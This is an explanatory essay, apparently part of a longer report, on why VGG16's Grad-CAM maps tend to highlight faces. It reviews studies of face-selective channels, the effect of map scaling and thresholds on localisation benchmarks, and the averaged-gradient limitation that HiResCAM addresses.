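*Beyond saliency* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2017) compared VGG16 with VGG-Face, which has the same 16-layer structure but was trained on 2.6 million photographs of faces. Its maps start with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than Grad-CAM. This method passes the network's output for the winning class backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its amount among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. A second step, modelled on human visual attention, keeps the areas that stand out from their surroundings.

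VGG16 classified a photograph of a girl holding a puppy as a Labrador retriever, and its map highlighted the dog's face. VGG-Face's map highlighted the girl's face and left out the dog. Eight more photographs each contain a human face and another prominent object. VGG-Face's maps highlighted the face in all eight, while VGG16's maps highlighted a feather boa, a pacifier, a bonnet, a microphone, swimming gear, a toy, a pair of sunglasses and a harp.

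Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, but they wrongly claim that VGG16 was never trained on images of human faces. ImageNet contains many photographs with people in them. Their explanation may still hold, because the classes the network was trained to distinguish matter more. ImageNet has a class for microphones but none for faces or for people in general. A map for "microphone" should therefore highlight the microphone, and a singer's face beside it is at most context.

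For the same reason, these pictures do not contradict the doctor-or-nurse maps, where the classes described people. They show that the map does not always highlight a human face in the photograph. But Li and colleagues chose the photographs to bring out the contrast, and the step modelled on human attention may have changed which regions stood out.

### How often maps fall on faces

The evidence that VGG16's Grad-CAM maps tend to highlight faces consists of examples. No study appears to have counted how often this happens or compared VGG16 with other architectures in this respect.

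The closest thing to a count of maps that land on faces is for AlexNet. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) repeated the doctor-or-nurse experiment with photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. They drew five training sets from these photographs, each with a different proportion of men and women, and fine-tuned an AlexNet on each set. In the most extreme sets, all the doctors were one gender and all the nurses were the other.

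Tong and Kagal then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per network by hand, 50 each for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. They counted a map as showing gender bias if the highlighted region significantly overlapped the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy they reported between men and women.

| Men to women among the doctors in training (reversed for nurses) | Maps on the face or head, out of 200 | Wrong predictions among those maps | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
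|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 38 | 19 | 19.4 |
| 3 to 1 | 40 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 1 to 1 | 32 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 36 | 8 | 9.2 |
| All women | 38 | 14 | 25.9 |

Only 16 to 20 percent of the maps landed on the face or head. Even when every doctor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, about four maps in five highlighted something else. The number of face maps rose only from 32 in the balanced network to 38 in the last one, although the accuracy gap was more than ten times as large. Tong and Kagal concluded that such maps are a poor guide to how biased a network is, since without a balanced network for comparison, someone who saw 38 face maps could not tell whether that was a lot.

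Tong and Kagal's result weakens the claim by Selvaraju and colleagues that Grad-CAM helps to detect bias, but the two experiments differ in more than architecture. Tong and Kagal froze the convolutional layers during fine-tuning, so all five networks had identical channels and could differ only in how they used those channels. This may be one reason the number of face maps was so stable.

In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, 19 of the face maps belonged to female doctors and male nurses, whose gender suggested the wrong occupation. The network misclassified 15 of those 19 people, or 79 percent, compared with about 40 percent of all female doctors and male nurses. Among male doctors and female nurses with face maps, it misclassified 4 of 19, which is close to its usual error rate for them. We would expect this pattern if the network was using gender. However, the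 numbers are small, and the calculation requires knowing each person's gender and occupation. With that information, it is easier to compare the groups' accuracies directly.

Tong and Kagal also trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using training data that linked basketball to both men and red jerseys. Clothes were the more useful clue, and most of the network's maps highlighted the jersey and shorts instead of the face or head.

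Researchers have since developed better ways of measuring where maps fall, but they have applied them to pictures of faces. *Attention IoU* (2025) scores, from 0 to 1, how well a heatmap matches a hand-checked outline of a facial feature, such as the hair or nose. It tests ResNet-50 classifiers on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) calculates how the activated area is distributed over the parts of the face. Its experiments include a VGG16, but one built for face recognition. These measurements show which parts of a face a map covers, but not whether the map falls on the face rather than on, for example, a uniform. To obtain the missing count, someone would have to apply a score like the one in *Attention IoU* to photographs of whole people, with separate outlines for face, hair,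 clothes and tools, and compare VGG16 with other networks trained on the same images.

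## Why object classifiers learn to respond to faces

Retraining the doctor-or-nurse network on balanced photographs moved its maps from faces to clothes and a stethoscope, so face-centred maps must depend partly on what a network learns from its training images. ImageNet has no class for faces, but networks trained on it still develop channels that respond to faces.

### What training on class labels rewards

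Each training photograph comes with the name of one class. The training program runs the photograph through the network and measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class c. In terms of class scores, the loss is

−log P(c) = log(1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(S_j − S_c))

The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, not on where the evidence was in the photograph or how much of the object the network used.

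Suppose a network has two classes, "husky" and "malamute". In a photograph of a husky, the dog's body adds 4 to both scores and its face adds 2 to the "husky" score alone. The loss is log(1 + e^−2), or about 0.13. If the network did not respond to the body, the loss would be the same, because the two 4s cancel. If it did not respond to the face, the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69.

Training also adjusts the network less once one cue works well. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is P(c) − 1, so the push to raise that score has a strength of 0.4 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A network that already recognises huskies reliably by their faces therefore gets little training signal to learn what their legs look like.

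With 1,000 classes, the body is also useful because it distinguishes dogs from teapots. Grad-CAM starts from the class score, so a body that raises the "husky" and "malamute" scores equally can still appear in both maps. The argument therefore explains why a network would learn to detect faces, but it does not predict that the rest of the animal will be missing from the map.

Heads make good cues because they are compact, look similar from one photograph to the next and differ between classes. A head often fits inside the window of a single conv5_3 cell. Bodies change shape with posture and can be hidden behind furniture, but the eyes, nose and mouth keep their arrangement. *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks* (Crawford, Margalit and colleagues, 2020) describes human faces as largely consistent in their features and in how those features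 are arranged. Differences between classes matter especially in ImageNet, where nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals and more than 100 of those are dog breeds. Two breeds may have much the same body but different ears, muzzles and markings.

### Channels reflect the classes

If this account is right, what a network's channels respond to should depend on the classes it has to separate. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to check this in *Network Dissection*, by automatically labeling channels with the concepts they detect. They collected images in which annotators had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, and ran each network on them. For each channel, they kept only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and measured how much these places overlapped with each concept. They counted a channel as a detector for its best-matching concept if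 the overlap exceeded 4 percent of the total area covered by either the channel's places or the concept.

A channel can mark at most 0.5 percent of the total area, so it can't score much higher than four percent on a common concept. If dogs filled 5 percent of the total area, a perfect dog detector would score 10 percent. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, human raters accepted 71 percent of the names that the method gave to channels they could interpret.

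In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba used the method to compare networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by scene, such as "kitchen" or "coast". Dog detectors were the most common object detectors in both an AlexNet and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the versions trained on Places, the most common were water detectors for AlexNet and airplane detectors for ResNet.

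They also trained a Places-trained AlexNet further on ImageNet, and some channels that had detected other things came to detect ears and dog heads. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that 135 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer kept their concept during this retraining. One of the others changed from hair to dog at an early stage. This is good evidence that ImageNet's classes produce dog detectors, since only the training data changed and the architecture stayed the same.

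### Channels for human faces

Dog breeds explain why a network would learn to detect dogs' faces, but not why it would respond to human ones. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found a channel that responds to both human and animal faces. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet and was trained on ImageNet. They built a program that displays every channel's activations on live webcam video. Channel 151 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer responded to human faces despite changes in size, pose and lighting. It also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces.

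Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect faces, which appear in many ImageNet photographs, because they provide partial information that helps it tell its classes apart. This is plausible, but they identified the face channel by watching what activated it, which does not show how the network used it. Naming a channel after the images that activate it most can also mislead. Another channel in the same display responded most strongly to dog faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket, even though none of its top nine images contained flowers.

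VGG16 also has channels of this kind, at least when it is trained on scenes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined all 512 channels of conv5_3 in a VGG16 trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places. The channels matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. More than one channel matched "head", although none of the 365 classes is a head or a person. The evidence from conv5_3 is less direct for the ImageNet version of VGG16. Yu and colleagues found that patches showing dog faces clustered together by their activations in that layer, but such a cluster can come from many channels that each respond to something else.

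Channels like these can form without class labels. *Network Dissection* also reports detectors for people's heads in two AlexNets trained without labels, one to reassemble scrambled images and the other to colour black-and-white photographs. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without their labels, to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. It developed units that responded selectively to faces, as did an AlexNet trained with labels.

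These results broaden the argument from training without refuting it. Training a network to tell every photograph apart from every other also rewards the use of cues that differ between images, such as faces.

### Training without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested whether a network must be trained on faces to learn to respond to them. They used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every ImageNet photograph they could find that contained the face of a human or another primate, including faces in cartoons and artworks. They also dropped every class with fewer than 640 photographs left. This cut the training set from 1,281,167 photographs to 662,619, and from 1,000 classes to 736. An AlexNet trained on the remaining photographs was about as accurate on its 736 classes as a normal AlexNet was on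 all 1,000.

Xu and colleagues looked for face channels by showing both networks photographs of faces and of 204 kinds of object. They counted a channel in the last convolutional layer as face-selective if its average activation was higher for faces than for every kind of object, by a statistically significant margin. The deprived network still developed such channels, but they were less selective than the normal network's. When both networks got new final layers and learned to tell 133 people apart, the deprived network did slightly better.

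A face channel can therefore develop without photographs of people, though they make it more specific. The network may still have learned about faces from the remaining photographs, which included dogs, cats and other non-primates after the screening. Those animal photographs alone could produce a channel like the one that responded to both humans and lions.

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169. In one experiment, they trained each network on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs, once without people and once without people or animals. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer to separate faces from objects. Removing the animals made no significant difference to the share of units that tracked faces.

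Zhao and colleagues also showed the networks objects that happen to look like faces, but the results for VGG16 were less clear. When its original training included animals, VGG16 labelled 37 percent of these objects as faces, compared with 31 percent of ordinary objects. Without animals, the figures were 38 and 35 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Both versions were poor classifiers, labelling about a third of ordinary objects as faces, so neither result is strong evidence about a fully trained VGG16.

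Some researchers have looked for face-selective units in networks with random weights. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports finding them, and that training on 500 classes without recognisable faces made them less selective. Prince and colleagues also found such units in an untrained AlexNet, but their selectivity was weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures, while that of units in the trained network did. This suggests that training on varied images produces a dependable face detector and that the architecture alone does not.

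### From a channel to a map

A face channel can make a Grad-CAM map highlight faces only if the score for the chosen class is sensitive to that channel. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its weight for the class, so a face channel with a weight of zero for "microphone" adds nothing to the "microphone" map, however strongly it responds to a singer's face.

Lesion experiments test this kind of dependence by setting a channel's activations to zero and measuring what the network can no longer do. Bau and colleagues did this for VGG16 in a 2020 study. For each scene class, they ranked the channels of conv5_3 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at telling that class from all the others. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on this task. The table shows their results for "ski resort".

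| Channels set to zero | Accuracy for "ski resort" (percent) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing 20 channels almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Most channels therefore matter little to any given class, and a head channel will be important for some classes and nearly irrelevant to others.

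Some of the classes that depend on a head channel are unexpected. A detector of people's heads was among the four most important channels for "bedroom". The top four for "ski resort", where people would be expected, detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the activations of the channels for beds, sofas and heads rose in places where the picture showed none of these things. People presumably appear in many photographs of bedrooms, so a network can use them as evidence even though a bedroom does not need a person in it.

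Prince and colleagues ran a similar test on face-selective units in their AlexNet trained without labels. They set all of these units to zero, in every layer at once, and used a simple classifier they had trained on the network's output to measure how much accuracy fell for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It fell most for dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". Removing scene-selective units affected different classes, and the two patterns of loss had a slightly negative correlation of −0.21.

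This is the most direct evidence that a network uses its face units to recognise ImageNet classes, and it suggests two reasons for having them. Faces help to tell dog breeds apart, and photographs of seat belts and cradles often include a person wearing the belt or a baby in the cradle. A face highlighted in a "seat belt" map could therefore be evidence the network used. However, the experiment removed units from many layers and used a different kind of training, so it does not measure how much any one channel of conv5_3 contributes to a class in VGG16.

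### What retraining can pick up

Classes such as "nurse" and "person" are not in ImageNet, so a network needs further training to learn them, and the new classes can use any face channels it already has. Crawford and colleagues took VGG16 networks trained on ImageNet, froze the convolutional layers and retrained the top to classify people's gender from cropped grey photographs of faces. Accuracy was above 98 percent, though the networks may partly have learned to recognise individuals, because the collection had only 101 people, photographed from 15 angles each. Still, the convolutional weights had not changed, so the information the networks used was already present in the channels.

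They also made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels, and compared them with maps from VGG16 networks originally trained on faces. The face-trained networks relied more on the eyes and nose, while the ImageNet-trained ones relied more on outer features such as hair, particularly for gender. The reliance on hair fits the doctor-or-nurse maps, which highlighted hairstyles as well as faces. It also suggests that "face" is too narrow a name for the cue, because a coarse map often cannot separate a face from the hair around it.

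Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one VGG16 to recognise faces and another to recognise objects. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, each network did worse than the other on the task it was not trained for. An ImageNet-trained VGG16 has face channels that are good enough to separate men from women in a small collection, but they are a by-product of learning to classify objects.

The study by Zhao and colleagues also has the most relevant figures on how many units are involved. In their main experiment, they again retrained only the final layer of networks pre-trained on ImageNet to separate faces from objects. They showed each network 300 new photographs of faces and 300 of objects, and checked which units feeding the final layer had activations that correlated with correct answers. Between 10 and 20 percent of the units tracked faces, 20 to 30 percent tracked objects, and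 fewer than 10 percent tracked both. For VGG16, which has 4,096 such units, 10 to 20 percent would be roughly 400 to 800.

The units behind these figures were in the second fully connected layer, so they are not the channels from which Grad-CAM builds its map. About one in 20 unrelated units would pass the significance threshold by chance. The final layer had just been trained to separate faces from objects, so a correlation with its outputs shows that the units carry information about faces, but not that any ImageNet class depends on that information. ImageNet's curators did not blur faces until 2021, long after VGG16 was originally trained, but Zhao and colleagues cite the blurring as a reason to treat their networks as never having been exposed to human faces.

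### Other architectures

None of these experiments found face channels to be peculiar to VGG16, and most of the evidence comes from AlexNet. An AlexNet trained on scenes has a channel for heads, as VGG16 does, according to the *Network Dissection* project page by Bau, Zhou and colleagues. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, between 10 and 20 percent of units tracked faces in all five networks, including ResNet101 and DenseNet169, which have very different designs. VGG16 was also among the least likely to mistake face-like objects for faces, at 13 percent compared with 20 percent for DenseNet169. If VGG16's Grad-CAM maps highlight faces more often than those of other networks, the cause is more likely to be how its later layers use the channels, or how Grad-CAM turns them into a picture, than an unusual number of face detectors.

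## How scaling and thresholds leave only the face visible

A classifier can rely equally on a face and on clothes and still produce a map that highlights only the face. Grad-CAM divides each map by its largest value, so each cell is shown relative to the strongest one. If the evidence from the face is concentrated in a few cells and the same amount of evidence from the clothes is spread over many, the clothes look faint, and a threshold can remove them from the map entirely.

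### A face and clothes that count equally

In a network with global average pooling, a cell's value in the map is proportional to its share of the class score. For example, one channel might respond to a face and be active in one cell, while another responds to clothes and is active in eight.

| | Face | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Active cells | 1 | 8 |
| Activation in each cell | 4 | 1 |
| Channel weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |
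| Value of each cell in the map | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Total over all cells | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of each cell after scaling | 1 | 0.125 |

The face and the clothes contribute equally to the score, so removing either channel's activity would lower it by the same amount. But the map shows the clothes at only 12.5 percent of the face's strength, which is blue on a blue-to-red scale. When Selvaraju and colleagues turned their maps into boxes, they cut off everything below 15 percent of the maximum, which would remove the clothes.

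The clothes look weak only because the face is there. If the person turned around and the face channel became inactive, the largest value in the map would be 0.25, and all eight clothing cells would appear at full strength, even though their contribution to the score would be unchanged. Colours therefore can't be compared between two maps, even for the same network and class.

*Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) gives a similar example with a bird, where one channel responds to the head and another to the body. The two channels have similar peak activations, 64.7 for the head and 59.2 for the body. The body channel is active over a larger area, so its average over the grid is 9.9, compared with 2.5 for the head channel. But the head channel has a weight of 0.04 and the body channel only 0.01, so they contribute almost equally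 to the class score, 0.100 and 0.099.

In the map, the head channel reaches 64.7 × 0.04 = 2.6 and the body channel reaches only 59.2 × 0.01 = 0.6, or 23 percent as much. If these were the only two channels, any part of the body where the body channel's activation is less than about two-thirds of its maximum would fall below the 15 percent cut.

Bae and colleagues argue that training tends to produce such weights, because a channel for a small part has a low average and needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. This is plausible, but nothing in training requires the head and the body to contribute equally, and one example does not show how often they do. The argument does not apply to the original VGG16's weights, because that network has no global average pooling, but the scaling works the same way in any network.

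### How many cells a face covers

If two pieces of evidence have the same total and each is spread evenly, the wider one falls below the 15 percent cut once it covers more than about 6.7 times (1 / 0.15) as many cells as the other, so the size of the face in the photograph matters. The table shows the results for VGG16's 14 × 14 grid, assuming a square face aligned with the cells.

| Width of the face (pixels) | Cells it covers | Cells at which equally important clothes disappear |
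|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 7 |
| 32 | 4 | 27 |
| 64 | 16 | 107 |
| 96 | 36 | 241 (the grid has only 196) |

In a full-length photograph, a standing person's head is about 30 pixels high, so the face covers about four cells. The clothes could easily cover 40, which would put them at 10 percent of the maximum. In a close-up, the clothes cannot cover enough cells to fall that low. Scaling therefore explains face-only maps of whole people better than those of portraits, unless the response to a large face is confined to one or two cells. Scaling might explain the PASCAL photograph in which the finished segmentation covered only two people's faces, but we would need the map's unscaled values to tell.

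VGG16 takes an image of only 224 × 224 pixels, so many faces become small when a photograph is scaled down to fit. A face 400 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 22 pixels, less than two cells of the heatmap.

Enlarging the map also makes a small response look bigger. Suppose one cell has a value of 1 and all its neighbours are 0. Bilinear interpolation turns it into a smooth peak that fades to zero 16 pixels from the cell's centre in each direction. The part above the 15 percent cut is about 27 pixels wide, nearly the size of the head in a full-length photograph.

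Thin objects, by contrast, can fall below the threshold because their importance is spread over many cells. A stethoscope tube 4 pixels wide fills only a quarter of the width of each cell it crosses, and the map can't show anything narrower than a cell. If the tube crosses 15 cells and matters as much in total as a face in one cell, each of its cells has 7 percent of the maximum value. This is consistent with one of Selvaraju and colleagues' maps, which missed very thin bicycles, a failure they attributed to the coarse grid. A finer grid would show the tube more accurately, but the tube would still cross many cells and could still fall below the threshold.

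### The same problem in object localisation

In weakly supervised object localisation, researchers train a network on class labels alone and then use its maps to find whole objects. They usually draw a box around the largest connected region above a cut-off. They count the box as correct if its overlap with an annotator's box is at least 50 percent of the area the two boxes cover together. If the map covers only the most discriminative part of the object, such as a bird's head, the box is too small.

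The cut-off is a choice. *Hide-and-Seek* uses 20 percent of the maximum for AlexNet and 30 percent for GoogLeNet, values picked by looking at a few training images. A 10 percent cut-off would keep the clothes in the example above, and the highlighted region could grow from one cell to nine.

Bae and colleagues tried three changes to a VGG16 with global average pooling:

- They averaged each channel only over cells with more than 10 percent of its highest activation, so that a channel for a small part no longer needs such a large weight. This requires retraining the network.
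- They set negative channel weights to zero when building the map. A channel that responds to cats' bodies may have a negative weight for "dog", but a dog's body can activate it too, which makes the dog's body fainter in the "dog" map.
- They set the cut-off at 35 percent of the map's 90th percentile, the value that 90 percent of its cells do not exceed. If many channels peak in the same place, they can make the maximum extremely high, but this hardly affects the 90th percentile.

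The table shows how often the box was correct when the network did not also have to guess the class. The bird images are from the CUB-200-2011 dataset.

| Change to VGG16 | Birds (percent correct) | ImageNet (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.68 | 59.65 |
| Averaging over active cells | 64.10 | 62.38 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 64.30 | 60.44 |
| Percentile cut-off | 65.90 | 62.08 |
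| Zeroed weights and percentile cut-off | 76.42 | 62.77 |
| All three | 80.72 | 62.68 |

Applying a different cut-off to the same maps improved the result for birds by 12 points. Because the network has global average pooling, every cell above a positive cut-off adds to the class score. Parts of the birds outside the original boxes had therefore contributed to the score, but too weakly to pass the old cut-off. The gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Bae and colleagues suggest that telling bird species apart depends on smaller parts, and that ImageNet photographs often contain several objects.

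A percentile cut-off can be too low when few cells are active. In the face-and-clothing example, only 9 of the 196 cells are active, so a cut-off at the 90th percentile is zero. That keeps the clothes, but it would also keep any other cell with a positive value, however small.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, tested the percentile method more strictly by giving every method its best cut-off. They averaged scores over required overlaps of 30, 50 and 70 percent. For VGG16 on birds, the percentile method scored 63.16, against 64.54 for simple division by the maximum. On ImageNet, the percentile method was slightly ahead, 61.77 to 60.85. Much of its earlier advantage on birds may therefore have come from correcting a badly chosen cut-off. This supports the idea that the cut-off causes many head-only boxes, but not that percentiles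 are the best remedy.

### Training the network to use more of the object

Other remedies are meant to make the network respond to the whole object. *Hide-and-Seek* divides each training image into square patches, for example 16 patches of 56 × 56 pixels, and hides each with a probability of one half. The hidden patches change each time the image is used in training. When a dog's face is hidden, the network has to recognise the dog by its legs or tail. *Hide-and-Seek* fills the hidden patches with the average colour of the training set, which keeps the first layer's average responses about the same as for complete images. No patches are hidden at test time.

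The method improved AlexNet's localisation on ImageNet from 54.90 to 58.68 percent, but classification accuracy fell from 60.23 to 58.68 percent. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, a VGG16 trained with hidden patches of 32 × 32 pixels located 71.57 percent of the birds, compared with 53.68 percent without hiding.

*Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* hides parts of the channels instead of the image. It removes everything above conv5_3 in VGG16 and adds two parallel classifiers. During training, the method finds the region most important to one classifier and sets the activations there to zero before passing them to the other, which then has to rely on other regions. For a picture of a horse, one classifier used the head and hind legs and the other used the forelegs. The method scales both classifiers' maps to between 0 and 1 and keeps the larger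 value in each cell.

Scaling each classifier's map separately would solve the face-and-clothing problem for localisation. If one classifier found only the face and the other only the clothes, all nine cells would reach 1. But the combined map would no longer show that a clothing cell contributed only an eighth as much as the face cell.

In the published results for VGG16, the share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a correct box was 45.8 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for CAM. On birds it was 45.9 percent, compared with 37.1 percent. However, in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) questioned whether methods like these had really improved on CAM, because researchers had used different cut-offs and scaling and had often tuned their methods using annotated boxes.

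Choe and colleagues gave each method the same number of annotated images for tuning, the same training time and its best cut-off. Adversarial complementary learning then lost its advantage over CAM. Both scored 45.5 percent on ImageNet, and on birds it scored 44.8 percent to CAM's 45.8. In their example of a duck, CAM's map peaked sharply on the face, while the maps from both newer methods spread over the body. Yet the boxes were about equally good with the best cut-off for each method, so CAM's map evidently included the rest of the duck at low values.

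The evidence for Hide-and-Seek is mixed. Choe and colleagues first found that it raised VGG16's box accuracy on birds from 71.1 to 76.2 percent, but the gain disappeared when they used the fully trained networks and a stricter measure. Kim and colleagues then showed that the gain depended on how they scaled the maps. The table gives their scores for VGG16, again with the best cut-off for each method. Min-max scaling sets the lowest cell to 0 and the highest to 1.

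| Method | Birds, min-max scaling | Birds, division by the maximum | ImageNet, min-max scaling | ImageNet, division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.71 | 64.54 | 60.02 | 60.85 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.71 | 69.83 | 60.59 | 61.16 |
| Adversarial complementary learning | 57.38 | 56.82 | 57.43 | 57.17 |

With min-max scaling, one very low cell can raise the scaled values of the other cells so much that the box covers nearly the whole photograph. Grad-CAM's ReLU usually prevents this. When maps are divided by their maximum instead, as in Grad-CAM, Hide-and-Seek has a clear advantage on birds but almost none on ImageNet. Hiding patches, as Hide-and-Seek does, therefore seems to help VGG16 find more of a bird, though by much less than the 18-point gain in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

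As a baseline, Choe and colleagues used a blob in the middle of every picture, with no network. It gave a correct box for 52.5 percent of ImageNet photographs and 59.7 percent of the birds. A VGG16-based network that learned from about five annotated photographs per species reached 86.3 percent on birds, about ten points more than the best of the methods that learn from class labels.

### Why lowering the cut-off is not enough

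If the body is present in the map at low values, the obvious solution is to lower the cut-off. This works only if the background is fainter still. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with ducks, whose feet are usually out of sight while the water around them is in plain view. Water may then be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. In terms of probabilities,

P(duck | feet) / P(duck | water) = [P(feet | duck) / P(water | duck)] · [P(water) / P(feet)]

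If this ratio is below 1, any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues proved that, even if a map showed these probabilities exactly, a single cut-off could perfectly separate the object from the background only if every part of the object were at least as strong evidence as every part of the background. A map for "nurse" could have the same problem if a hospital bed were stronger evidence than the nurse's shoes.

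They suggest adding training pictures of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks. They also suspect that bird collections are difficult for these methods because every photograph contains a bird, so the network does not need to learn what separates birds from their surroundings. A doctor-or-nurse classifier has the same problem, since nearly every training photograph shows a person.

Users rarely have annotated boxes for choosing a cut-off. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that localisation became significantly worse when they selected the network using only class labels and the cut-off using only the image. Using automatically generated boxes recovered most of the loss.

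Researchers are still working on partial coverage. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a branch to the network that uses a sigmoid function to turn each class's score into a probability independently of the other classes. Setting negative weights to zero generally improved localisation for CAM and Grad-CAM maps from this branch, in both VGG16 and ResNet-50. This extends the finding by Bae and colleagues to Grad-CAM, although in a network with a different output. The Grad-CAM maps located objects badly unless the branch was trained with much more weight on the class in the picture than on each absent class.

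### A good box or a correct explanation

Localisation researchers treat a map that covers only the face as a failure, but the same map may correctly show what the classifier used.

In Choe and colleagues' results, the VGG16 that gave correct boxes for 71.1 percent of the birds identified the species correctly for only 26.8 percent. They had selected it for the accuracy of its boxes, and many networks located objects best early in training, before they had learned to classify them well.

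A remedy that improves the boxes can therefore make the explanation worse. Hide-and-Seek trains a different network, so a highlighted uniform in its map does not show that the original network used the uniform. Setting negative weights to zero removes the channels that lower the score. Suppose that another channel in the face-and-clothing example is active in the same eight clothing cells, with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.25. The clothes then have no overall effect on the score, but with negative weights set to zero, the map highlights them exactly as it did without the second channel. Changing the cut-off is safer because it does not change the values in the map.

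But a face-only map may also be an incorrect explanation. In the original example, the clothes provided half of the evidence and the finished map left them out, so it is a poor explanation as well as a poor box. We cannot tell from the map alone whether the classifier used the clothes too or only the face.

In a network with global average pooling, adding up the unscaled values over each region can show whether the face mattered more than the clothes. The cells over the face and the cells over the clothes each add up to 2.0, so the two regions mattered equally. In the original VGG16, such totals are only a rough guide because Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

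## Averaged gradients and highlighted regions the network does not use

Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the photograph that has no effect on the class score, because it gives each channel a single weight even when the network uses that channel differently in different parts of the image.

### What the average leaves out

In a network with global average pooling, averaging each channel's gradients into a single weight loses no information, because all the gradients in a channel are equal. This is true no matter how many fully connected layers follow the pooling, because those layers receive only the channel averages.

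In VGG16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. Training could give a face channel large weights in the upper rows, where the heads of standing people usually are, and weights near zero in the lower rows. The gradients would then differ between the top and bottom rows, and their average would be wrong for both.

The last pooling step makes the gradients more uneven still. It passes a gradient to only one conv5_3 cell in each 2 × 2 group, so at most 49 of a channel's 196 cells have a nonzero gradient, but Grad-CAM multiplies all 196 by the same weight. This misplaces the colour only slightly, because each discarded cell touches the one that pooling kept.

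A more serious problem is that most of the gradients in the average come from other places in the picture. Suppose a channel responds only to faces, and the one face in the photograph covers 2 × 2 cells. Those cells fall in at most four of the 49 pooling groups. The other 45 or more groups contain no face, but each still contributes a gradient, because the software picks one cell to receive it even when all four activations are zero. That gradient measures how the score would change if a face appeared there. How strongly Grad-CAM colours the real face therefore depends on all 49 gradients, including the 45 or more from places with no face.

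### Two cells are enough

The table uses one channel with two cells, each with an activation of 2. It compares Grad-CAM, which multiplies both activations by the average gradient, with multiplying each activation by its own gradient. The values are before the ReLU.

| Gradients | Average gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
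| 3 and −1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 6 and −2 |

If the two cells have gradients of 1 and 0, slightly changing the second does not affect the score. Grad-CAM still colours both cells equally, and both appear at full strength after scaling.

With gradients of 1 and −1, the map is blank, even though the first cell raises the class score and the second lowers it. With gradients of 3 and −1, Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally, even though the second still lowers the score. The second cell could be a face in any of these cases.

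### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their method, High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping or HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the channels:

H(i,j) = Σ_k ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j)

HiResCAM uses the same ReLU, scaling and enlargement as Grad-CAM, and despite its name, its grid is no finer. It does preserve the differences between gradients at different positions. Grad-CAM can only add or subtract each channel's whole pattern of activations, while HiResCAM can strengthen one part of the pattern and reverse another.

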